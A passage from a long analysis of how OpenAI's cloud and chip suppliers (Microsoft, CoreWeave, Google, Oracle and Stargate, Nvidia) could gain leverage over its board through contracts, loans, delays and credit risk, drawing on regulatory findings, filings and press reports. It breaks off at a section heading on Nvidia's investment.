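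Microsoft could still make it harder for rivals to supply OpenAI. A rival might have to keep a site and its electricity supply available while Microsoft decided whether to take an order. If the rival expected Microsoft to take it, it might not prepare a serious bid, which would leave OpenAI with fewer offers and probably higher prices. Microsoft would also learn about OpenAI's plans early. FTC staff found that such partnerships already gave cloud companies information about developers' infrastructure needs.

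To shut a rival out completely, though, Microsoft had to take the order itself and pay for chips and buildings that Hood's team was reluctant to finance. Deep News described a meeting at which Jon Tinter, a Microsoft executive, asked Altman what Microsoft should do if OpenAI needed hundreds of gigawatts, at a cost of trillions of dollars. OpenAI's team answered that Microsoft could build the capacity or let a willing supplier do it. Using the right of first refusal to keep Oracle out would therefore have been a very expensive way to put pressure on OpenAI's board.

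If Microsoft declined an order, OpenAI could still find another supplier. A more serious danger was that Microsoft might accept an order and deliver it late, which could leave OpenAI short of capacity for months after it had turned down a rival's offer. The companies have not published any penalty for late delivery, and the delays in Wisconsin show that Microsoft could deliver late without intending to harm OpenAI.

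For the API, however, OpenAI had no other supplier to turn to if Microsoft declined to add capacity. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had already affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds, but it redacted what Microsoft had done. A shortage of API capacity would also have reduced the revenue the two companies shared. The new terms did not change OpenAI's reliance on Azure for existing work, so Microsoft could still have caused great harm by interrupting that work.

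The reporting suggests that Microsoft often chose to let orders go to other suppliers. In December 2024 it approved a second round of negotiations between OpenAI and Oracle. By October 2025, the month Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, OpenAI had budgeted $450 billion for servers through 2030, according to The Information. Deep News put Microsoft's expected share at about $135 billion, or 30 per cent.

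### The cost of using another cloud

Permission to buy compute elsewhere is less useful if switching providers is difficult. The FTC staff report came out in the same month as the new terms, but it relied mainly on information the companies had submitted by September 2024 and still described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Staff warned that exclusivity restrictions could discourage a developer from changing clouds even after a partnership had ended.

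Their most concrete evidence came from OpenAI's own move to Azure. OpenAI agreed to the move in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still under way 17 months later, in December 2020. Public code is an indirect guide to its progress, and OpenAI was much smaller then, with fewer engineers but also far less to move.

Changing chips can also make it harder to switch clouds. Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips, and developers can use Amazon's and Google's own AI chips only through those companies' clouds. A developer that changes both cloud and chip may have to rewrite the software that controls the chips. The Oracle deal largely avoided this problem because OpenAI could keep using Azure's platform. Oracle was therefore an easy first step away from Microsoft's data centres, but OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's software.

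Staff also thought a developer that needs money and compute from the same company may accept a longer spending commitment than it otherwise would. OpenAI's new Azure commitment raises a similar concern, because OpenAI promised to buy more from Microsoft as part of the deal that let it use other suppliers.

Staff warned about how these contracts could work but did not show that the contracts had prevented any particular move. They said the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

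### The British decision of March 2025

The Competition and Markets Authority ruled on the partnership six weeks after Microsoft announced the new terms. Microsoft admitted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the time limit for reviewing influence that old had passed, which made the admission less damaging. The regulator therefore had to decide whether that influence had since become control over OpenAI's policy.

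The regulator examined Microsoft's investment and role in governance, its supply of compute, and its rights over OpenAI's technology. On investment and governance, it found that Microsoft had few formal powers but had used its position as the largest funder to "exert considerable influence". That influence had limits, since OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Microsoft and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from banks. Its board had also grown from four members to ten, most of them independent.

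Microsoft's rights over the technology gave it some say in which deals OpenAI made. In early 2023 OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, although the published decision doesn't establish that Microsoft stopped it. OpenAI did reach a deal with Apple, after Microsoft appeared content to let it proceed.

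On compute, the regulator concluded that Microsoft could still exert "a high degree of influence" after the January changes. It accepted that the changes reduced OpenAI's overall reliance on Microsoft, but said they had "important limitations", including that the API remained exclusive. It said only that they "may reduce" Microsoft's ability to use compute to put pressure on OpenAI.

All this still fell short of de facto control, which requires the power to determine a company's policy, not just to block some of its plans. OpenAI had found new investors, sought other suppliers of compute and pursued deals with third parties, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. Microsoft also pointed to ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched in August 2023 and aimed at Microsoft's own business customers.

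The decision may not prove much, because the two companies changed their compute terms during the inquiry and the regulator relied on those changes before anyone could see how they worked in practice. The regulator was entitled to do so, since it was judging the partnership in its current form.

The legal test for control also excludes much of the leverage that matters to a board. By blocking a restructuring or delaying a product, a supplier could extract a concession from the directors without determining the company's overall policy. The regulator found that Microsoft may have used one of its investor protections over OpenAI's planned restructuring in a way "consistent with a high degree of influence", but this did not amount to control.

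OpenAI's evidence changed during the inquiry. It first told the regulator that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it made a submission about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs", and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. OpenAI was seeking looser terms by then, so it had a reason to stress Microsoft's power, which it may have had a reason to play down earlier. The regulator blacked out the five inputs and most of the examples, so it is hard for outsiders to judge which account was more accurate.

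## CoreWeave: a supplier that borrows against OpenAI's contracts

In March 2025, less than two months after Microsoft loosened its terms, OpenAI signed a large contract with CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them to AI developers. Microsoft had provided most of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, partly because Microsoft was short of data centres. OpenAI was therefore buying directly from one of Microsoft's suppliers.

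CoreWeave (2025) valued the first contract at up to $11.9 billion. A second contract, in May, was worth up to $4 billion, which OpenAI will pay through 2029, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. In September CoreWeave (2025) announced a third, worth up to $6.5 billion, for training OpenAI's next models. Together the contracts are worth at most about $22.4 billion, less than a tenth of the $250 billion of Azure services that OpenAI promised to buy that October. Microsoft still had its right of first refusal when OpenAI signed these contracts, so it had presumably declined the work or waived its right.

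The first contract also gave OpenAI a small stake in CoreWeave. According to a quarterly filing by CoreWeave (2026), the company issued about 9 million shares to a "strategic customer" on 31 March 2025, worth $350 million at its IPO price. Microsoft owned part of OpenAI while supplying it, but the published terms give CoreWeave no shares in OpenAI and no say over its directors.

### What the contract allows each side to do

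CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which Altman and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, signed in May 2025, sets general terms for OpenAI's orders. Separate order forms set the prices and quantities. CoreWeave filed the agreement publicly but blacked out many of the time limits. The first contract runs under an earlier master agreement, dated 7 March 2025, whose terms may differ.

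Under the published terms, neither company can terminate at will, but either can do so if the other becomes insolvent or fails to fix a serious breach in time. CoreWeave can suspend the service only to obey a legal order or a regulator, for maintenance that OpenAI has agreed to, because of an event outside its control, or because OpenAI has ignored a notice about an undisputed bill. It cannot terminate because OpenAI has used the chips unlawfully or broken CoreWeave's acceptable use rules. Its only remedy in that case is to have OpenAI cover third-party claims against CoreWeave.

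After a termination, CoreWeave must normally keep the service running for a minimum period, which gives OpenAI time to move its work. If OpenAI caused the termination by not paying, this duty depends on conditions that CoreWeave has blacked out. CoreWeave must also try to resell the servers or find another customer for them, and deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI owes.

CoreWeave has no equivalent of Microsoft's old consent rights. Either company can transfer the agreement in a merger or corporate reorganisation without the other's approval, so CoreWeave could not have used the agreement to block OpenAI's recapitalisation. OpenAI may have the stronger position, because the agreement provides for its consent to a change of control, presumably of CoreWeave, although the sentence before that provision is blacked out.

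OpenAI also seems to have generous payment terms on the first contract. CoreWeave's loan documents calculate the expected income on a "net 360 basis", matching the bills from months 1 to 3 with the cash due in months 13 to 15. This implies OpenAI pays about a year after being billed. If it used the $11.9 billion of compute evenly over five years, it could owe CoreWeave about $2.4 billion at any time. The documents also mention upfront payments but give no amounts, so OpenAI may have paid for some capacity in advance.

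The cost of late delivery depends partly on the confidential order forms. CoreWeave's accounts allow for revenue it may lose through delays, which suggests that at least some customers pay less when capacity is late. If an event outside CoreWeave's control stops the service for 30 days, OpenAI can cancel the affected order and recover any unused prepayment. Otherwise, the master agreement caps most claims and excludes compensation for lost revenue. Neither limit applies to wilful misconduct, so CoreWeave would risk far more by delaying capacity on purpose than through incompetence.

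In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that one of CoreWeave's data centres was late and that the affected customer had accepted a new schedule, which preserved the contract's full value. Alpha Spread (2025), an investment research site, attributed CoreWeave's delays to an outside company that was slow to construct the buildings. The customer may well have been OpenAI, since at the end of December CoreWeave renegotiated the loan behind OpenAI's first contract and promised the lenders monthly updates until May 2026, with confirmation from a construction consultant where possible. Whoever the customer was, waiting was probably quicker than starting again with another supplier.

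### How OpenAI's payments support the loans

Microsoft can pay for much of its building from its profits. CoreWeave has to borrow, and it persuades lenders to provide the money by showing them contracts with its customers. For OpenAI's first contract, the financing works roughly like this:

1. CoreWeave signs the contract with OpenAI and transfers it to a subsidiary.
2. Lenders led by Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG agree to lend up to $2.6 billion in instalments, and take security over a subsidiary's assets.
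3. CoreWeave's subsidiaries spend the loan on servers and install them for OpenAI.
4. OpenAI pays to use the servers, and the subsidiaries use that money to pay the interest and repay the loan by August 2030.

CoreWeave (2025) announced the loan in July 2025. The company had drawn $1.7 billion by the end of March 2026, at an effective interest rate of 9 per cent.

The lenders therefore depend on OpenAI's ability to pay, although they have lent it nothing. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), the renegotiated loan, contains two main tests of whether enough money is coming in. The first, which began in February 2026, requires the subsidiaries to have billed or received, over three months, at least 85% of what the contract should have produced. If the contract should have produced $600 million, the subsidiaries need $510 million.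 If they billed only $450 million, CoreWeave could pass the test by adding $60 million of its own money. Since late October 2026 it has been able to do this in no more than three months out of any four, so it cannot hide a long shortfall. The second test, which applies from October 2027, requires the subsidiaries' income to be at least 1.4 times the payments due on the loan.

If the subsidiaries default, the lenders can claim against them and against CoreWeave, which has guaranteed the loan, but have no comparable claim on OpenAI. The loan documents mention an "Interparty Agreement", which may govern dealings between the lenders and OpenAI. In project finance, such agreements often let lenders take over a failed borrower's side of a contract, so that the customer still gets its service and keeps paying.

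The lenders have some control over changes to the contract. CoreWeave's subsidiaries must not change important project contracts, which almost certainly include OpenAI's, in ways that materially harm the lenders. Other changes that matter to the lenders need the consent of Morgan Stanley or MUFG while that bank keeps more than half of its original share of the loan. The bank cannot unreasonably refuse consent.

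This could limit OpenAI's directors even though the lenders have no direct power over them. Suppose the board decided, for safety reasons, to train fewer models, and asked CoreWeave to cancel half of the remaining order. Intrator might agree, hoping to win more business from OpenAI later. The banks would have much less reason to agree, because they only want OpenAI to keep paying until 2030. OpenAI could leave the chips idle, but it would probably still have to pay for them.

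Lenders seem to regard OpenAI as a riskier customer than some of CoreWeave's others. In March 2026 CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion loan against a contract with a customer it did not name. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026), an announcement by CoreWeave's law firm, reports that the loan was rated A3, well within investment grade, so the customer was probably not OpenAI. The effective interest rate was 7 per cent, against 9 per cent on the earlier loan that depends on OpenAI. A fall in general interest rates explains some of the difference. But CoreWeave guaranteed the OpenAI loan and gave only limited guarantees on the other, which should have made the OpenAI loan cheaper.

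### What CoreWeave could make the board do

As long as OpenAI pays its bills, CoreWeave has little leverage over OpenAI's board. The directors would have good reason to doubt a threat to switch off OpenAI's chips, because carrying it out would breach the contract, expose CoreWeave to unlimited damages and stop the payments that service the loan.

It would also alarm CoreWeave's other lenders, and CoreWeave has to keep borrowing. It owed $25.1 billion at the end of March 2026. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 CoreWeave's net interest expense was $846 million, on revenue of $3.66 billion. CoreWeave also planned to spend at least $37 billion on equipment and buildings over the year, almost three times its expected revenue. It needs lenders to trust that it won't abandon the contracts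 it borrows against.

OpenAI would still suffer if CoreWeave withdrew. The first contract covers running OpenAI's services as well as training, so OpenAI's customers might notice. Replacing the chips could take months, since other suppliers are short of them too. Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* that CoreWeave's capacity was "sold out" in August 2026. But OpenAI could move its most urgent work to Azure or Oracle and postpone some training, which it could not have done in November 2023.

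CoreWeave's loss if OpenAI withdrew is harder to estimate, because its filings do not name its largest customers. In the first quarter of 2026, "Customer A", probably Microsoft, provided 45 per cent of its revenue. The largest customer a year earlier had provided 72 per cent. OpenAI could be "Customer B", which provided 20 per cent, or "Customer C", which provided less than 10 per cent but owed 22 per cent of the unpaid bills, as a customer with a year to pay might.

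CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it has contracted for but not yet earned, is a better guide to the future. According to Alpha Spread, one customer accounted for 85 per cent of it at the start of 2025, but by November no customer accounted for more than 35 per cent. The backlog then grew from $55.6 billion to about $132.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, helped by customers such as Meta, which signed a new order in March (CoreWeave, 2026). Unless OpenAI has signed more contracts, its $22.4 billion is at most 17 per cent of the total.

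CoreWeave would not lose all of that money either, because it could rent the chips to someone else. Nvidia has agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, under a contract that runs until 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Lenders are also becoming more flexible. In August 2026 CoreWeave announced a loan that allows it to find new customers for the chips when the original contracts end. Losing OpenAI might have threatened CoreWeave's survival in 2025, but by late 2026 it would more likely have been a serious setback.

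That estimate assumes demand for chips stays high. If OpenAI stopped paying because the whole AI industry was in trouble, CoreWeave would be looking for new customers when demand was low. Each company is therefore more exposed to the other's financial failure than to a deliberate threat.

CoreWeave would have more leverage if OpenAI ran short of cash. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave when it expects to be unable to pay its bills within the next four months. CoreWeave has redacted what happens after the warning, but it would at least have time to ask for better terms, such as faster payment or money in advance, before a missed payment gave it the right to suspend the service. After a missed payment, a threat to suspend would be lawful and much more credible, and OpenAI's directors might have to cut other spending or raise money on poor terms to satisfy CoreWeave.

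Other customers help finance CoreWeave. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, counted $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter of 2026 and another $9 billion in expected prepayments. Under OpenAI's first contract, CoreWeave seems instead to be, in effect, lending to OpenAI. This suits OpenAI while it is growing, but a large sum could come due after its business has started to weaken.

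### Google Cloud and shared capacity

OpenAI also turned to Google in 2025, even though Google's Gemini models compete directly with ChatGPT. In June, Reuters cited unnamed sources as saying that the two companies had agreed on a cloud deal in May. It also reported that Google would meet part of OpenAI's needs with Nvidia chips rented from CoreWeave. OpenAI said soon after that it had no plans to use Google's own AI chips on a large scale, which should make it easier for OpenAI to leave Google.

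Google would lose less than CoreWeave from a break with OpenAI, and might gain if ChatGPT's users switched to Gemini, so a threat from Google would be more credible. But Google sells cloud services to many other companies, including OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They would be less willing to rely on Google if it cut off a customer that competes with it, and competition regulators would probably investigate. Google could more safely refuse to expand OpenAI's supply and keep scarce chips for Gemini, though it might do that without wanting anything from the board.

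OpenAI has to rely on its contract with Google for any CoreWeave chips it rents through Google, because the protections in its own CoreWeave agreement don't cover them. Microsoft has also rented capacity from CoreWeave. A failure at CoreWeave could therefore reduce the compute OpenAI receives from CoreWeave, Google and Microsoft at once, so OpenAI has fewer independent sources of compute than it has suppliers.

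## Stargate and the Oracle contract

OpenAI's contract with Oracle, reportedly worth more than $300 billion, is over thirteen times the size of its three CoreWeave contracts combined. It makes up most of a building programme that OpenAI calls Stargate. OpenAI first used that name for a joint venture with three other companies, but the venture barely came into existence. OpenAI later used the name for nearly all its data centre projects, several of which have been built.

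### The joint venture

On 21 January 2025 Altman, Ellison and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, joined President Trump at the White House to announce the Stargate Project, a new company that would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". OpenAI's *Announcing the Stargate Project* listed the first shareholders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank would be responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son would be chairman. GeekWire relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI would also have governance rights. OpenAI would therefore own part of its data centres and have a say in running them, neither of which was true of the Microsoft data centres it used.

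Futuriom's *Stargate Mysteries Multiply* (2025) reported that OpenAI and SoftBank had each put in $19 billion for 40 per cent of the venture, and that Oracle and MGX had minor stakes. At that price the venture would have $47.5 billion in equity, so more than half of the first $100 billion would have to come from lenders or later investors. The reported sums had probably been planned rather than paid, since Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, had told investors a month earlier that Stargate was not formed yet. Asianet Newsable's *Stargate AI megaproject falters* also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the venture had not secured any deals and that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about its terms.

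Even the first $100 billion included projects already under way, such as a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle was going to operate, according to S&P Global (2025).

The partners argued for months over who would own and control the sites. Meanwhile OpenAI tried to build data centres by itself, but lenders were wary of its heavy losses and unproven business. They offered much better terms if a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

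The Information found that by February 2026 the venture had no staff and was not developing any data centres. People involved called it a "shelved idea" in the same reporting, which The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* quoted. Since the venture built nothing, MGX's planned stake in it gave the company no hold over OpenAI's compute.

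SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building and will own a one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, which OpenAI will design and rent on a long lease. Son and OpenAI's team agreed to this after several long negotiations in Japan. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy. SoftBank also invested directly in OpenAI, on conditions that gave it a separate interest in OpenAI's restructuring.

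### The wider meaning of Stargate

OpenAI had already begun to use the name more broadly. In September 2025 a joint announcement (SoftBank, 2025) described Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". The platform included Abilene, five new sites and even OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave, for a total of nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. By April 2026 OpenAI was calling Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

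Claims of progress on Stargate can include projects in which the original partners have no part. Even on this broader definition, OpenAI was behind. The September announcement put it on course to secure 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, but The Information reported that it missed its target for commitments through Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI turned to Amazon, Google and the chip makers AMD and Cerebras to help cover its needs.

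In April 2026 OpenAI put a British data centre on hold, and Microsoft took over the lease of a site at Narvik in Norway that OpenAI had planned to use. OpenAI would rent compute there from Microsoft instead of dealing directly with the site's developer. One person told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy". OpenAI's weak credit therefore limits how far it can reduce its reliance on large cloud companies, even when none of them has exclusive rights over it.

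### What OpenAI agreed to buy from Oracle

Oracle had supplied OpenAI since Microsoft agreed to an exception in 2024, but the new contract was much larger. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published that July, announced an agreement to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. With the Abilene site, this would bring the two companies' projects to more than 5 gigawatts and two million chips. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) valued the deal at more than $300 billion over five years.

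That averages $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt. OpenAI expects revenue of only $36 billion in 2026, according to a company presentation described by the Financial Times and summarised in 券商中国's *科技巨头，爆雷* (2026), a Chinese report. It can pay Oracle only if it grows very quickly or keeps raising money. The presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, but also a total cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

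Oracle's accounts support the $300 billion figure. Oracle reported a backlog of $638 billion at the end of May 2026, 363 per cent more than a year before. At the end of August it was $664 billion, up $209 billion over the year, according to Oracle (2026). These figures imply that the backlog rose from about $138 billion to $455 billion between the end of May and the end of August 2025, the period in which OpenAI and Oracle announced their agreement. Other customers may have contributed to that $317 billion rise, but it is large enough to include a contract of the reported size.

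The start date is less clear. Futuriom described Oracle capacity as starting in 2026, but the largest payments seem to come later. In the year to May 2026, no customer provided 10 per cent or more of Oracle's revenue, according to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, a summary of Oracle's annual report. Oracle's revenue was about $67 billion, so OpenAI must have provided less than about $6.7 billion, which is roughly a ninth of the contract's yearly average.

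Oracle expected to earn about 12 per cent of its backlog in the following year and 34 per cent in the two years after that. If OpenAI's share, around half of the backlog, follows the same timetable, Oracle will earn about $38 billion from it by May 2027 and another $108 billion by May 2029, with more than half still to come. The five years probably start when each site opens, not when the contract was signed.

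Several companies own parts of what OpenAI rents. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, raised $15 billion in debt and equity for it, including $9.6 billion in loans from JPMorgan, according to the business news site BeBeez. Oracle was in talks to buy up to 400,000 Nvidia chips for as much as $40 billion and lease them to OpenAI. Crusoe and its investors therefore provide the buildings, Oracle provides the chips and runs the cloud, and OpenAI pays Oracle. The Financial News (2026) described Oracle as the owner of the data centres it supplies to OpenAI, which seems to oversimplify the arrangement at Abilene.

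In March 2026 Oracle told investors that some AI customers were paying for chips in advance or supplying their own. By June these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware, according to the business news site Verdict. Oracle linked them mainly to contracts it added to its backlog in 2026, months after OpenAI's contract, so OpenAI may have paid for little of that hardware.

Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders don't know what OpenAI would owe if it cancelled, whether Oracle must pay compensation for late delivery, when Oracle may suspend the service, or whether any of OpenAI's corporate decisions need Oracle's consent. One term has leaked. The Decoder reported that the two companies share the extra cost if a site is late or over budget, and also share any savings. Oracle would therefore lose money by delaying a site on purpose, but OpenAI would also pay part of the extra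 cost.

### Abilene, Shackelford and the dropped expansion

Abilene is the furthest along of the sites. In a statement of 20 November 2026, Oracle said the campus was nearly complete and that "Astra-6", presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was trained there. Oracle was trying to reassure investors, so "nearly complete" may be generous, but at least part of the campus must have been running for OpenAI to train one of the world's leading models there.

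Oracle's next campus of about a gigawatt is in Shackelford County, also in Texas. It has all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips within weeks, so some of the data halls must be close to ready. Those first racks would provide only a small part of the planned gigawatt.

| Site | OpenAI's partner | State of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, in buildings developed by Crusoe | Nearly complete in November 2026; in use for training |
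| Expansion near Abilene, 600 megawatts | Oracle | OpenAI declined it in early 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | Has all its permits; first Vera Rubin racks due around the end of 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | Banks lent $18 billion in late 2025 to start construction |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank's SB Energy | Construction began in October 2025 |

The September 2025 announcement included an expansion near Abilene. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI would not go ahead with it. Some people took this as a sign that Stargate was failing. Three days later, The Information reported that OpenAI itself had declined the extra capacity several weeks earlier. Neither report concerned the original campus, which Oracle continued to build.

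At the main contract's average price, 600 megawatts would have cost OpenAI about $8 billion a year. OpenAI turned it down with no known penalty, so this part of the plan was probably not yet a firm order. Oracle doesn't seem to have suffered much either, since its backlog rose by $85 billion in the quarter that ended in May. The episode shows that OpenAI can refuse new capacity from Oracle, but whether it can get out of orders it has already placed depends on unpublished terms.

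### How Oracle paid for the building

Oracle earns good profits from its older software business, but they don't cover the cost of the data centres. In the year to May 2026, its operations brought in $32 billion of cash and it spent about $56 billion on equipment and buildings, leaving free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion. Verdict reported that Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in shares during the year.

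On 9 July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Anything lower is "junk", which many institutions cannot hold. S&P expected Oracle to run a cash deficit of about $42 billion in the year to May 2027, nearly twice its earlier forecast (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). It also estimated that OpenAI accounted for around half of Oracle's backlog and called it a key credit risk. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would have data centres it could not fill. S&P considered Amazon, Google and Microsoft safer because they could use spare capacity for their own services (董, *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*).

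Some investors thought even the lower rating was too high. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that bond prices already implied a rating closer to junk. In September, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026) also argued that the rating was too high. That month the Financial Times reported that banks were struggling to sell the $18 billion of loans for the New Mexico campus. They were quoting prices of 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, at which they would have lost $1.6 billion to $2 billion if they sold all the loans. Banks that cannot sell such loans have less room to make new ones, which could affect Oracle's later sites.

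Oracle responded by promising, at an investor day on 28 October, to raise no more than $20 billion from the markets from its 2027 through its 2030 financial year, apart from refinancing old debt. It raised the full amount within days. It sold about 86 million shares at $116 each and roughly $10 billion of notes, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The notes pay between 7 and 8.65 per cent, so they will cost Oracle at least $700 million a year in interest. In February Oracle had said it did not expect to sell further bonds in 2026 beyond a plan to raise up to $50 billion. Unless the November notes were part of that plan, Oracle needed more money than it had expected.

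On 12 November insurance against an Oracle default cost about 3 per cent of the insured debt per year, up from less than 0.6 per cent a year earlier, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). Dubitsky, a longstanding critic of Oracle's credit ratings, counted $135 billion of debt and another $300 billion of binding leases and equipment contracts. He argued that Oracle's rating was six notches too high and that OpenAI was "essentially renting" it. His forecast of a default is much gloomier than S&P's, but his remark about renting fits the history of the deal. Lenders had wanted Oracle's name on the leases because they did not trust OpenAI's.

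In its statement on 20 November, Oracle wrote that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" and that any future media reports to the contrary would be wrong. It did not identify the reports. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, noted that the post appeared one minute after the American markets closed. Oracle added that its private talks with vendors were only "additional options", so it may have been expecting a story about those talks. Its shares rose as much as 3.3 per cent in late trading.

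"Fully funded" must include more than the $20 billion that Oracle had just raised, which was less than half the deficit that S&P forecast for a single year. Oracle expects to fill the gap partly with customers' prepayments and hardware that customers supply, and partly with vendor financing, in which equipment makers let it pay later, so it still owes that money. It expects positive free cash flow from December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 financial year begins, and more than $30 billion in the following financial year. OpenAI would have to provide much of that. The statement is therefore good evidence that Oracle can pay to finish the data centres, but not that OpenAI can afford the rent.

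### Who has leverage over whom

If Oracle withdrew its compute, OpenAI would struggle to replace it. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts to all its customers in the three months to August 2026. At that rate, another supplier would need about a year and a half to deliver 5 gigawatts, even if it already had the land and electricity and served no other customers. OpenAI could move some work to other clouds sooner, but it would probably have to delay training its next large model.

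Most of the 5 gigawatts that Oracle is building for OpenAI is unfinished, so OpenAI does not yet depend on Oracle for the full amount. Oracle has already borrowed the money and signed the leases, which gives OpenAI a strong position during construction. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once a seller has spent heavily on something for one buyer, the buyer can ask for better terms because the seller can't get its money back by walking away. As more sites open, OpenAI will have more to lose, and the balance should shift towards Oracle.

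Using that position would still be very costly for Oracle. At the contract's average price, cutting off OpenAI for three months would cost Oracle $15 billion in revenue, compared with its total revenue of $19.3 billion in the quarter to August 2026. Oracle would have to keep paying rent and interest, and a further downgrade would reduce its bonds to junk status and force some investors to sell them. In November 2023 Microsoft could have used OpenAI's machines for its own products. Oracle has much less use for the machines it runs for OpenAI, so OpenAI's directors would have good reason to doubt a threat to cut off service while OpenAI was paying its bills.

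If OpenAI missed a payment, Oracle would have to choose between accepting less money and finding other customers. Suppose OpenAI owed $60 billion for a year's compute and offered $45 billion. Oracle would gain by replacing OpenAI only if other customers would pay more than $45 billion for the same machines, after allowing for the months they stood idle. In late 2026 they might, since chips are scarce and Microsoft has already taken over one site that OpenAI gave up. In a slump they almost certainly would not, and Oracle would have to accept the lower offer. Oracle's threat to replace OpenAI would therefore be most credible when demand for AI is strong, which is also when OpenAI is least likely to run out of money.

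Oracle has shown some patience by agreeing to share the cost of overruns and carrying on at Abilene after OpenAI refused the expansion, but it looks more anxious than patient. A supplier with Microsoft's AAA credit rating could let a large customer pay a year late. Oracle has less room to wait, because it has promised investors a return to positive cash flow within about eighteen months, and its own creditors and landlords expect to be paid on time.

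Oracle's anxiety makes it less likely to threaten OpenAI's board but more likely to make requests of it. Oracle could seek prepayments, security for OpenAI's debts or regular access to its accounts, and it would have reason to object to any decision that slowed OpenAI's sales. For example, if the Safety and Security Committee held back a major model for six months, OpenAI might need to postpone some of its payments, and Oracle might be unable to agree even if it sympathised. Nothing public suggests that Oracle could overrule the committee, but without Oracle's agreement the directors would have to find the money elsewhere or reconsider the delay.

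## Chip makers as suppliers and shareholders

Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle have all used Nvidia's chips to serve OpenAI, so a shortage at Nvidia could delay several cloud providers at once. Since the autumn of 2025, OpenAI has also dealt directly with the chip makers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras. Most of these deals involve shares, loans or guarantees as well as chips.

### Several clouds, one chip maker

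In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) described its platform as the only one that runs in every cloud. Google and Amazon design their own chips but also rent out Nvidia's.

To use invented figures, suppose four cloud providers each have a one in ten chance of delivering late in a given year. If their problems are unrelated, such as a missing permit at one site and bad concrete at another, all four will be late together about once in 10,000 years. If the cause is always a shortage of Nvidia's chips that affects all four, they will be late together about once in ten years. OpenAI's actual risk is somewhere between these two cases.

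Nvidia (2026) reported "certain supply constraints" in its quarterly filing of August 2026, so it presumably has some choice over whose orders to fill first. But OpenAI gets much of its Nvidia hardware through other companies. In the same filing, Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. To put pressure on OpenAI, Nvidia would have to hold back chips from companies like Oracle or Microsoft, which would lose business and might well complain to regulators.

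A company that only sells chips also cannot switch off a running service. The chips that Oracle has installed at Abilene will keep working even if Nvidia objects to OpenAI's board. Microsoft could have stopped ChatGPT within hours in November 2023, but Nvidia could only delay the next data centre. OpenAI would have months to respond, although adapting its software to other chips would probably take longer. Buying from Nvidia's rivals would still leave a shared risk, because all four chip makers rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their most advanced chips.

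### How Nvidia's $100 billion became $30 billion

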